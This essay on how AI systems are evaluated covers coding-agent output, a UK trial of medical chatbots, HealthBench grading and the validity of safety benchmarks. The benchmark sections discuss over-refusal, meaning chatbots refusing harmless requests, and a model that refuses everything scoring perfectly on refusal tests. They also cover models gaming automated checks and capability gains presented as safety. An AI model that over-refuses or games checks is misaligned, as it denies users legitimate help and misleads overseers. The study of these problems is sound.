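A manager who counted lines of code would conclude that AI had made developers 17 times as productive, but releases rose by 30%. The paper's headline comparison, a 180% rise in commits against a 30% rise in releases, slightly exaggerates the contrast. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for fully autonomous agents, which can't release software directly. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

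Demirer and colleagues think human work is the bottleneck. Somebody still has to review the code and decide what to release, and extra code is a poor substitute for that person's time. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and human effort. This measures how easily one can replace the other, and 0 would mean not at all. A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, shows what this implies:

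output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25 (1 − 1/0.25 = −3). When code and review both equal 1, output is 1. Doubling code alone raises output to 1.21, and even an unlimited amount of code would raise it only to 1.26.

Releases are closer to what users care about but are still a proxy, since a release may contain one small correction or a year's work. The researchers therefore looked at four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. More new apps were appearing overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The new apps may not be very good, or people may need longer to find them. The data can't separate these explanations, and they leave out software that companies write for their own use.

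Anthropic reported a similar count in 2026, when its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, because writing code is only part of the job. He calculates that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' effective output, though some of his colleagues disagree. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which can't be determined by counting lines.

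### Adding the missing qualities

Some of what the tests miss would be easy to check automatically. Many projects already use linters, which are programs that detect formatting errors. Other software can measure how much of a patch the model's own tests run, and a script can check whether every function has a description. But a test can run a line of code without checking the result, and a description can be wrong. If developers trained models on these checks, Goodhart's law suggests that the models would write more tests and descriptions, but not necessarily better ones.

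Readability and fit with the project are harder to check. One issue in METR's first study required a function that could cut text without splitting an emoji. The human programmer called an existing function to count the characters. Claude wrote a new function to find where each character ended, and added three checks that the user had supplied the right kind of input. Those additions could be sensible caution or clutter, depending on how the rest of the project is written, and a test of the function's output won't show which.

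The qualities worth adding also depend on what the code is for. A script that somebody will run only once needs little documentation. METR considers whether readable code will matter less if AI agents take over maintenance, but thinks this somewhat unlikely because documentation and tests are useful in any large project.

Human reviewers can judge all these qualities together, but each new model needs another round of paid reviews, whereas tests are cheap to rerun. If a review took 20 minutes and a reviewer cost $100 an hour, reviewing 500 patches would cost about $17,000 per model. A random sample of 100 would cost about $3,300, with a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points. That would be enough to reveal a gap as large as the one METR found, but not to rank the leading models. An AI company could easily afford either before a launch, but it couldn't pay people to score every patch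 a model writes in training.

An LLM judge would be much cheaper. Epoch AI already uses three models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change merged into Codex, an OpenAI coding tool whose code is public. This should be better than counting lines, because padding a patch doesn't necessarily make it harder to reproduce. But it still measures effort, and a change that would take an engineer a week may be of little use.

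METR raised the question of whether an LLM judge can predict what maintainers would accept in 2025 but didn't test it, and the question is still open. The patches from METR's later study would be good material for a first test, but a simple agreement rate could be misleading. Maintainers would have merged only about four in ten of the AI patches that passed the automated tests, so a judge that rejected all of them would agree with the maintainers about 60% of the time. A useful judge would have to pick out the acceptable patches and reject the others for the reasons a maintainer would give.

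It would also help to know how often two maintainers of the same project agree about a patch. METR had two maintainers for scikit-learn but divided the patches between them, so its results don't include that figure. If two maintainers often disagree, a judge can't be expected to match both.

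## Medical advice: test scores and what members of the public got from the chatbot

Someone who asks a chatbot about a sudden headache usually can't check the answer the way a maintainer can read a bad patch and reject it. She also has to decide which symptoms to mention and what to do after reading the answer. Most medical tests for AI models skip these steps because somebody has already selected and written down the relevant facts. A model could therefore score well and still be of little help to her.

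### A trial with 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared what three models could do alone with what people got from using them. Three doctors drafted ten scenarios about common conditions, from a cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Each scenario described symptoms, daily life and medical history, and included some irrelevant facts. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed which of five courses of action was best, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

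The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine having these symptoms. Participants chose a course of action and named every condition they thought relevant, and a response counted as correct if it included at least one condition from the doctors' list. Three randomly chosen groups used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Most participants did two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

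When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming one. If a third of the chatbot users named a relevant condition, for example, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

The gap was much smaller for the course of action, which is the more important decision. The models alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time, and people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time. So even someone who gave the model the whole scenario and copied its answer would often have gone to the wrong place. The chatbot users did about as well as the control group, and all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. With 600 responses per group, the margin of error on a difference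 between two groups is five to six percentage points, so the trial could have missed a small benefit or harm.

### Where the information got lost

The researchers also checked how often the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition at any point in a conversation.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
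| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The average score was about 26 points lower in conversations with participants than when the models were given the full scenario, and at least another 34 points lower for participants' final answers. Command R+ scored lowest when given the full scenario and highest in conversation, though the margins of error for the conversation scores overlap.

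Part of the first loss occurred because people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned further symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited what the chatbot could usefully say.

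The chatbots made mistakes too. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the chatbot gave a participant in Britain part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

The second loss happened when people chose among the chatbot's suggestions. A conversation contained 2.21 possible conditions on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

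The University of Oxford's press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), blames the fall in accuracy on the chatbots' inaccurate and inconsistent information. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of a symptom-checking chatbot, attributes it largely to incomplete or misleading information from users. Each explanation accounts for part of the fall. But symptoms that users left out cannot explain why people ignored a correct suggestion already on the screen. The wrong suggestions beside it probably made it harder to recognise.

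The participants weren't ill, and each earned £2.25. Someone in real pain has more reason to persist and doesn't have to take her symptoms from a written scenario, though she may also be too frightened to think clearly. The artificial setup could have lowered everyone's scores, but it doesn't easily explain why the chatbot users named fewer relevant conditions than the control group, who had the same scenarios and pay.

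### Exam questions and simulated patients

Trials with people are slow, so Bean and colleagues tested two quicker substitutes. The first was MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. They selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score on a topic with the results of the people who had used that model for the matching scenario. These scores and results were largely uncorrelated. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

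This is good evidence that a high exam score doesn't guarantee good results for users. It is weaker evidence that exam scores are unrelated to those results. Only six questions were about tinnitus and ten about subarachnoid haemorrhage, so chance could have shifted those scores enough to hide a real relationship. The comparison was also mainly between topics, while a hospital or developer usually wants to choose between models. Three models are too few to show whether the one with the best exam score helps people most.

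The second substitute was a simulated user. The researchers told GPT-4o to act as a patient without medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and let it consult each of the three models. In 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, doing better than the human participants on both measures.

The simulated patients were also far more uniform than real people. The researchers ran every combination of model and scenario ten times, and in 26 of the 30 combinations the simulated patients chose the right course of action either every time or never. Real people given the same scenario left out different details and drew different conclusions.

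Simulated patients' scores on a scenario weakly predicted people's scores for choosing a course of action. With GPT-4o, people scored about 3.3 points higher on scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher. For naming conditions, simulated patients' scores did not predict people's scores with any of the three models.

The researchers tried only one kind of simulated patient. A better one might forget symptoms or misread the advice as people do, but its developer would need results from real people to know how often it should make these mistakes.

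### Letting the chatbot ask the questions

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the three models they tested are now old. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. No one seems to have published a repeat of the study with 2026 models.

The researchers also point out that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter. Breda and colleagues tested this idea in a much larger study, though also with an old model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 people described their own symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot in the Fitbit app, assigned at random. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

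The researchers checked those lists against diagnoses that 1,228 participants said they had received from a healthcare provider. Two of the interviewing versions asked standard questions from medical training, and their lists of five possible diagnoses included the right one 77.5% of the time. The figure for the two that chose their own questions was 72.1%, which was not significantly different. On average, the interviewing versions were 27.6% more accurate than the version that let users lead the conversation, which is how most chatbots work by default.

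This suggests that better questions can recover some of what users leave out. But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, not what the participant concluded from it, so their accuracy figures don't measure the larger loss in the Oxford trial. In their study, the chatbot was also more accurate than clinicians who read the same conversations, but those clinicians couldn't ask their own questions, which is a large part of what doctors do.

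Simulated cases suggest that models are still weak at interviewing patients. In *MentalHospital* (2026), a virtual psychiatric clinic, the best models scored higher than human experts for expressed empathy (2.16 against 1.22) but lower for interviewing (3.72 against 4.25). *MTDiag* (2026), a set of diagnostic conversations, cites a review of 39 medical benchmarks in which models scored up to 90% on knowledge questions and about 45% on practice-based tasks. So part of the gap between exam scores and performance in use appears even when no member of the public is involved.

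### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to test more than medical knowledge. It contains 5,000 conversations in which a model must answer the user's last message. TechRound reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries took part, and that their checklists, called rubrics, contain 48,562 criteria in total. Each criterion is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty. GPT-4.1 grades each answer against the criteria, and a program divides the points earned by the maximum possible.

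Suppose someone writes that a terrible headache came on suddenly last night and asks whether to lie down. The rubric below is invented.

| Criterion | Points available | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to get emergency care now | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Mentions bleeding around the brain as a possible cause | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Asks about other symptoms, such as a stiff neck | 4 | 0 | 4 |
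| Uses plain words | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Suggests waiting to see whether the pain passes | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Total | 22 | 13 | 4 |

Answer A scores 13/22, or 0.59, and answer B scores 4/22, or 0.18. If B had left out the advice to wait, it would have scored 12/22, or 0.55, almost as much as A, even though it still would not have told the user to go to hospital. Adding up points lets several minor strengths make up for one serious omission, and how easily this can happen depends on the weights the doctors set.

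Rubrics can reward many qualities that a multiple-choice exam cannot. According to National Law Review's *HealthBench*, the benchmark's themes include emergency referrals and context-seeking, which means asking for missing information. HTN (2025) reports that the criteria also cover whether an answer avoids technical jargon. These qualities might have helped the participants in Oxford, but HealthBench scores only the answer, so answer A gets 0.59 whether the user then goes to hospital or stays at home.

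### How far the graders agree

GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about whether an answer meets a criterion about as well as physicians agree with one another. Its macro F1 score, which measures accuracy with met and unmet criteria counting equally, is 0.709 out of 1. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians and found that they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

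Some of the physicians' agreement is due to chance. They marked 77% of criteria as met, and two physicians doing that at random would agree on 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65%, of cases. They actually agreed on 77.5%. Since nearly every case had two graders, this gives a kappa of roughly 0.36.

Physicians disagreed most about context-seeking (30.0%) and emergency referrals (25.8%), so HealthBench is least reliable on two of the qualities that exams leave out. Differences in how harshly individual physicians graded explained very little of the variation. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers, and disagreed about the ones in between.

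The odds of disagreement were also 2.55 times as high when the conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest filling these gaps when designing tests. That should make the scores more reliable, but it would make the conversations less like those in the Oxford trial, where more than half of the first messages the researchers read closely were incomplete.

Judging a chatbot's manner by reading its conversations is no easier. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two experts rated communication in 12 of the Oxford conversations. When a chatbot failed to reply, one expert treated the silence as a technical fault and the other as hostile behaviour.

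### Scores in 2026

Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion, so OpenAI adjusts HealthBench scores for length. It subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as corrected on 22 September, gives these scores out of 100.

| Model | Average length in characters | Original score | Adjusted score |
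|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

GPT-5.5 ranks first without the adjustment and last with it. Somebody who wants a short, usable answer has good reason to prefer the adjusted scores, but the scores are so close that a scoring decision can reverse the order. OpenAI thinks HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the leading models, above which differences in score mean little. It recommends a newer benchmark for clinicians' questions, HealthBench Professional, on which Astra scored 64.7.

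Chatbots also outscore doctors on these tests. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, in Becker's Physician Leadership, reports that physicians' answers scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, while GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in a version of ChatGPT made for clinicians. The physicians had unlimited time and access to the internet. But doctors don't normally write chat-style answers, as OpenAI acknowledged about the original benchmark, according to The Decoder. The format therefore favours the chatbots.

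Some critics object that OpenAI wrote the benchmark, supplies the grader and enters its own models. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski describes a 2026 dispute over a study that used HealthBench. A company whose product had scored poorly complained that the criteria were largely about style, and that the product had lost 20% on one answer for omitting a particular email header. The company had an obvious interest in discrediting the test, and a header might matter to a doctor who had asked for an email. But the study's peer reviewers had also worried about circularity, since the same norms can shape a benchmark, its scoring and the models it ranks.

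### Measuring what happens to people

*Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring effects on users directly. It describes tests of isolated questions and answers as static. Interactive evaluations follow how a conversation develops, or measure how using a model affects people over time. For example, researchers can identify manipulative language in a transcript, but they have to study the user to find out whether it changed her decision.

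Some harms build up over many replies that each look harmless. For example, someone might rely on a sympathetic chatbot for months and put off getting professional help. To study this, Ibrahim and colleagues would choose a realistic use, state how they expect the chatbot's behaviour to affect the user, and measure both the behaviour and the effect. They could measure changes in the user's beliefs, her dependence on the chatbot, whether she follows its suggestions, and how much she later regrets a decision. Questionnaires about regret or dependence need the same checks as well-being scales do.

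The Oxford trial measured effects on people, but only in one sitting. With repeated use, people might learn to describe their symptoms better, or they might stop consulting other sources. A longer study could record whether they see a doctor too late or make more unnecessary visits.

Such a study would cost much more. The Oxford researchers paid participants about £2,900 in total (1,298 × £2.25), whereas paying the same number of people £10 a month for a year would cost about £156,000. Neither figure includes the doctors' and researchers' time. The longer study might still miss rare harms. If a chatbot caused one user in 1,000 to delay treatment for a serious illness each year, researchers following 1,000 users for a year would expect to see only one case.

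Adam Mahdi, senior author on the Oxford study, compares testing with real users to clinical trials of medicines, according to mivision (2026). The comparison is reasonable as far as the stakes go, but unlike a medicine, a chatbot can change after it is tested. The Oxford results came out in February 2026, about 16 months after data collection ended, and by then OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model.

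Researchers also cannot ethically let vulnerable people come to harm to measure it. Chat logs record real use without creating new risks, but companies rarely share them, and the logs raise privacy concerns and seldom show what caused an outcome. Ibrahim and colleagues think simulated users are promising for studying dangerous situations, but warn that they can misrepresent marginalised groups.

OpenAI already uses simulated users to test long conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, and reports the percentage of the model's messages that comply with its safety policies. The poor predictions in the Oxford study matter less when the aim is to find faults, because a simulated user that provokes a dangerous reply has exposed a real fault in the model, even if few people would have written the same messages. A good result is harder to interpret, since real users may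 behave in ways the simulation didn't try, and OpenAI's figure doesn't measure how the replies would affect a person.

### What static tests are still good for

A static test is cheap enough for developers to run on every version of a model under the same conditions, so they can see whether a change made the model worse. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that such tests are a necessary starting point and work well for detecting toxic or illegal content.

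Developers could also use static tests to reject weak models, and run trials with people only on the few that remain. A model that misses a subarachnoid haemorrhage when it has all the facts is unlikely to recognise one from half of them. Users sometimes catch mistakes, as a few did in the Oxford trial, but a medical service should not rely on that. Such a screen might have stopped all three models in the Oxford trial before any participant used them, since they chose the right course of action only 49 to 65% of the time.

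Trials can also lead to better static tests. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest testing automatically for behaviours that an experiment has shown to affect users. For instance, a trial might show that people follow good advice more often when the chatbot gives one clear instruction before listing possible causes. A developer could then check thousands of answers for that order at little cost. It would still have to repeat the trial from time to time, especially after training a model to pass the check.

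## Safety benchmarks: whether tests that share a name measure the same thing

The Oxford trial could compare exam scores with decisions that real people made. Such a comparison is much harder for safety, because many harms are rare or go unrecorded. Researchers can still examine how a safety test was built and whether its results agree with those of other tests meant to measure the same quality.

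### How researchers build benchmarks

Andrew Bean, who led the Oxford trial, had earlier led a review of benchmark design, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025). In the review, 29 experts read 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The table gives some of their findings.

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Definitions that were contested, among those given | 47.8% |
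| Benchmarks scored at least partly by exact matching | 81.3% |
| Benchmarks scored at least partly by an LLM judge | 17.1% |
| Benchmarks scored at least partly by human ratings | 13.0% |
| Benchmarks that used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Articles that offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

About a fifth of the articles didn't define what they were measuring. Of the roughly 348 that did, about 166 used a contested definition, meaning the concept has many possible definitions or no clear one. Benchmarks for alignment, which test whether a model behaves as people intend, often had this problem, and the reviewers give "harmlessness" as one example.

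To score harmlessness by exact matching, researchers usually have to turn it into a multiple-choice question, such as which of two replies is safer. This tests whether a model can pick out the safe reply, but it may still write the unsafe one when asked.

The 53.4% is generous because it includes articles whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 35.2% compared their results with those of other benchmarks for similar concepts. The reviewers' classifications were moderately reliable, with an average kappa of 0.52 when two of them read the same article. They reviewed only conference articles, so the private tests that AI companies run before a launch may be better or worse.

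### Convergent and discriminant validity

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed two checks for a test. A test has **convergent validity** if its results correlate strongly with those of other tests of the same concept, and **discriminant validity** if they correlate less strongly with those of tests of different concepts. Campbell and Fiske also wanted researchers to measure each concept by several methods, since two tests may agree only because they share a method.

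For AI benchmarks, the natural thing to compare is how two tests rank the same models. Suppose one test ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four models differ by one place and one doesn't differ, so the squared differences add up to 4. Spearman's rank correlation is then:

1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8

A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

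Suppose a researcher has a multiple-choice honesty quiz, an honesty interview scored by an LLM judge, and a multiple-choice reasoning quiz. These invented figures show how the tests might correlate if they worked and if they didn't.

| Pair of tests | What they share | If the tests work | If format dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty quiz and honesty interview | Concept | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Honesty quiz and reasoning quiz | Format | 0.25 | 0.70 |
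| Honesty interview and reasoning quiz | Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the last column, scores on the honesty quiz predict quiz performance well but honesty in conversation poorly, and no one could tell this from the scores alone.

### Agreement among safety tests

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied these ideas to 56 benchmarks by running 53 models on them. Seventeen benchmarks covered capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge. The other 39 covered seven safety concepts: refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, ethics, privacy, bias and unsafe behaviour.

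The researchers dropped four benchmarks on which the better models scored almost alike and four on which scores depended mainly on following the answer format, leaving 48. In one of the latter four, the instructions specified a one-word answer, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two words, such as "west north". 47 models scored zero on those 52 questions.

Tests of the same capability usually ranked the models in similar ways, but tests of the same safety concept often didn't. For refusal, safety detection and bias, many of the correlations between tests were close to zero or negative. The average correlation within a concept was 0.29 higher for capabilities than for safety. This difference was larger among models released since October 2024 (0.38) than among older ones (0.21), so weak early models don't explain it.

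Individual answers showed the same pattern. The researchers tried to predict whether a model would get a particular question right, using either one trait shared by two tests or a separate trait for each. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate traits improved the predictions by 0.032 for pairs of tests of the same safety concept, compared with 0.012 for pairs of tests of the same capability.

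Some of this disagreement comes from the labels. Benchmark authors describe what they measure in so many ways that Desai and colleagues had to devise their own groups. Their "unsafe behaviour" group includes a test of sycophancy and a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, and there is little reason to expect more sycophantic models to have more of that knowledge. The weak agreement among refusal tests is more troubling, because nearly all of them check whether a model declines harmful requests.

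Capability tests had the opposite problem. Scores on tests of different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, agreed about as well as scores on tests of the same capability. The tests had convergent validity but little discriminant validity, so a high score on a "reasoning" test may show only that a model is generally good at tests.

### Scoring format and concept

To separate the effects of concept and format, the researchers used the tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal to estimate how much more similarly two tests ranked the models when the tests shared a concept, and when they shared a format (multiple choice, written answers matched against a stored answer, or written answers scored by an LLM judge). The coefficient was 0.138 for concept and 0.275 for format. When the researchers distinguished only between LLM-judged tests and all others, the coefficient for format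 rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to about zero (−0.058).

This evidence is weaker than it looks. All but one of the refusal tests in the comparison used an LLM judge, and none of the reasoning or comprehension tests did, so the effect of the scoring method is hard to separate from the effect of testing refusal. Reasoning and comprehension tests count as different concepts with a shared format. They agree closely, but that may be because capability tests generally agree, rather than because of the format.

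The exception is a multiple-choice refusal test from a collection called SG-Bench. It behaved like other multiple-choice tests, correlating at 0.50 with questions from the American law school entrance exam. This matches the pattern in the last column of the invented table, but it is only one test. In the analysis of individual answers, however, separate traits predicted answers to these two tests noticeably better than a shared trait did.

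Tests of bias allow a cleaner comparison, because several of them score gender and race separately. If these tests measured gender bias and racial bias, the gender scores from two benchmarks should agree better than the gender and race scores from one. Desai and colleagues found the reverse, with a difference in average correlation of 0.72. A model's gender bias score therefore depended much more on which benchmark produced it than on whether the questions were about gender.

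### Bias scores that follow reasoning or knowledge

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, includes questions that can't be answered from the short passages they come with. In one example, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't contain that information. A model might choose John because of a stereotype, or because it reasons carelessly and picks a name.

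BBQ has a separate bias score, but developers more commonly report its accuracy. Desai and colleagues compared how strongly BBQ accuracy correlated with reasoning tests and with other bias tests, ignoring the sign of each correlation. The average correlation was 0.15 higher for reasoning tests, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.23.

Scores on the other bias tests barely correlate with one another, so even a good measure of one kind of bias might correlate better with reasoning than with those tests as a group. But the gym question shows how the confusion could arise, which makes the statistical result more convincing. The result also matters in practice because, of the bias benchmarks studied, only BBQ-accuracy appeared in the launch reports for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A better score in such a report may show that a model reads more carefully, which is welcome, without showing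 that it is less prejudiced.

A fairness test from another collection, DecodingTrust, has a different flaw. The model receives a person's race, gender, age, education and other details, and predicts whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. The score is the difference between groups in how often the model predicts a high income. If it predicts one for 30% of men and 18% of women, the gap is 12 percentage points. A model that has learned more about real inequality may produce a larger gap and so score worse, and the results did track knowledge tests more closely than they tracked other bias tests.

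Richard Ren and colleagues had raised a broader version of this problem in *Safetywashing* (2024), which found that rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with a general capability score. A developer can then present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, perhaps without realising it. Desai and colleagues found a similar but small effect for tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour. On average, these tests' correlations with capability tests were only 0.04 stronger than their correlations with tests of other safety concepts.

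For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the link with capability was also negative, so a more capable model could look less safe. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and computer security, and models that know more science answer more of them correctly. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions, the researchers scored the refusals as wrong answers. A low score can therefore mean that a model lacks dangerous knowledge or that it declines to share it. These are different kinds of safety, because a user may be able to persuade a model that has the knowledge to share it.

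### Refusal and over-refusal

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a refusal test, which contains only harmful requests. Researchers therefore built over-refusal tests, which measure whether a model answers harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

Suppose model A refuses all requests, harmful or harmless. Model B refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones, and model C refuses 90% and 5%. The refusal test ranks them A, B, C, and the over-refusal test reverses that order. Most customers would choose C or perhaps B, and none would want A.

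This conflict was milder among the 53 models, where those that did better on refusal tended to do worse on over-refusal, with an average correlation of −0.42. OR-Bench, one of the over-refusal tests, fitted the over-refusal label much better than it fitted reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

A negative correlation doesn't by itself show that the tests measure two things. If models differed only in how readily they refuse, the tests would rank them in exactly opposite orders, and the correlation of −1 would make one test redundant. At −0.42, one ranking accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the other (0.42² ≈ 0.18), so refusal scores can't predict most of the variation in over-refusal. Some of that unexplained variation is noise, but some probably reflects how well each model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, which neither test can measure alone.

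These tests are an example of a better metric capturing something an earlier one missed. People had complained that chatbots refused reasonable requests. Researchers turned the complaint into a construct with its own tasks and found that it traded off against the score developers were already trying to raise.

### Whether weak agreement is a fault

Desai and colleagues don't treat low correlations among safety tests as proof that the tests are bad. They compare the tests to the Apgar score, which midwives and doctors use to assess newborns by adding up points for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour. The five signs need not rise and fall together, and the total is useful because each sign can reveal a different problem.

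Bias may also cover several different problems. One model might give women worse career advice, another might misread dialect, and a third might do neither but repeat stereotypes in stories. Tests for these problems would rank the models differently, and all the tests could be accurate. It would then be a mistake to report one of the results as "the bias score". If safety is a cluster of loosely related qualities, as some philosophers think well-being is, a table of separate results describes it better than a total.

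If weak agreement with others of the same concept doesn't count against a test, its developers need another way to show that it works. They have to state which part of the concept it covers and then test that narrower claim, for instance by comparing two tests of biased career advice. The articles that Bean's team reviewed often defined their concepts too loosely for anyone to do this.

Strong agreement between tests can mislead too. Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the abilities researchers extract from many benchmark scores with standard statistical methods are often little more than stand-ins for model size. The models in Desai and colleagues' study with published sizes ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Two tests can agree across such a range simply because large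 models beat small ones on both, yet disagree about the few leading models a customer is choosing between. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for general ability.

### What an average assumes

In *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2026), Nathanael Jo and Ashia Wilson argue that anyone who treats a score as a measure of ability is relying on a theory of ability, whether or not they state it. Reporting average accuracy, for example, assumes that every question is equally informative and that mistakes are random. Models regularly violate the second assumption, because rewording a question can shift their answers systematically.

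One study ran seven small models on eight tasks and analysed the same results under four theories. Average accuracy and item response theory, which accounts for each question's difficulty, mostly ranked the models alike. But one model with the same accuracy on two tasks received a lower ability estimate on the task with easier questions.

The other two theories broke ability down into skills, and their conclusions differed more. Models did badly at recommending films. Under one theory, this task needs social reasoning, so the poor results lowered the models' social reasoning scores. Under the other, a lack of general knowledge could also explain the poor results, so the same answers led to markedly higher social reasoning scores.

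Suppose two models each refuse 98 of 100 harmful requests. One complies with two requests for help with shoplifting, and the other with two about nerve gas. Their average scores are equal, so anyone who considers one model safer is judging some failures to be worse than others.

### Three readings of a safety score

Suppose a launch report gives a model a score of 94% on a refusal test. The main views about what thermometer readings mean suggest three ways to read that score, each of which needs different evidence: as an estimate of a real disposition in the model, as a useful predictor of harm, or as a record of what happened in the test.

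Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, defends "methodological realism", in which researchers assume that AI systems have stable hidden attributes, build measures of them, and count consistent and predictive results as evidence that the attributes exist. On this view, the 94% score estimates the strength of a real disposition to refuse harmful requests. Tests of that disposition in different formats should give consistent results, as very different thermometers did for the freezing point of mercury, and results on one set of tasks should predict behaviour on another.

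The benchmarks that Desai and colleagues examined don't supply much of this evidence. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, come closer. They study propensities, meaning a model's tendencies to behave in particular ways. More of an ability is normally better, but a propensity can be too strong as well as too weak, so they give each task a band of suitable values. The chance of success is:

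P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's propensity, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band, a sets how sharply success falls off at the edges, and A scales the curve so that it peaks at 1.

In one of their examples, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average winnings are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A very cautious model takes the $10, and a reckless one tries for the $500. They put the band for risk aversion between −3 and 1. With a standard slope, a model at −1 is certain to choose well, one at either limit has about a 54% chance, and one at 3 has about a 4% chance.

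The researchers pushed six families of models towards one extreme or the other on four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion and a readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge. They report that estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and that propensity and ability together predicted it better than either alone. A realist needs results like this, but none of the four propensities is a direct measure of harm, and a tendency that researchers have deliberately induced may be easier to detect than one that arises by itself. Refusal would be a natural propensity to study next, since models can also refuse too much or too little.

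An instrumentalist treats a safety score as a predictor of harm. The disposition doesn't have to be real, as long as models with better scores cause less harm. Testing this would require pre-release scores for many models and a record of the harm each caused after release. None of the studies in this section makes that comparison. Desai and colleagues compare tests with other tests, and Jo and Wilson agree that real outcomes should be the final standard but don't measure any.

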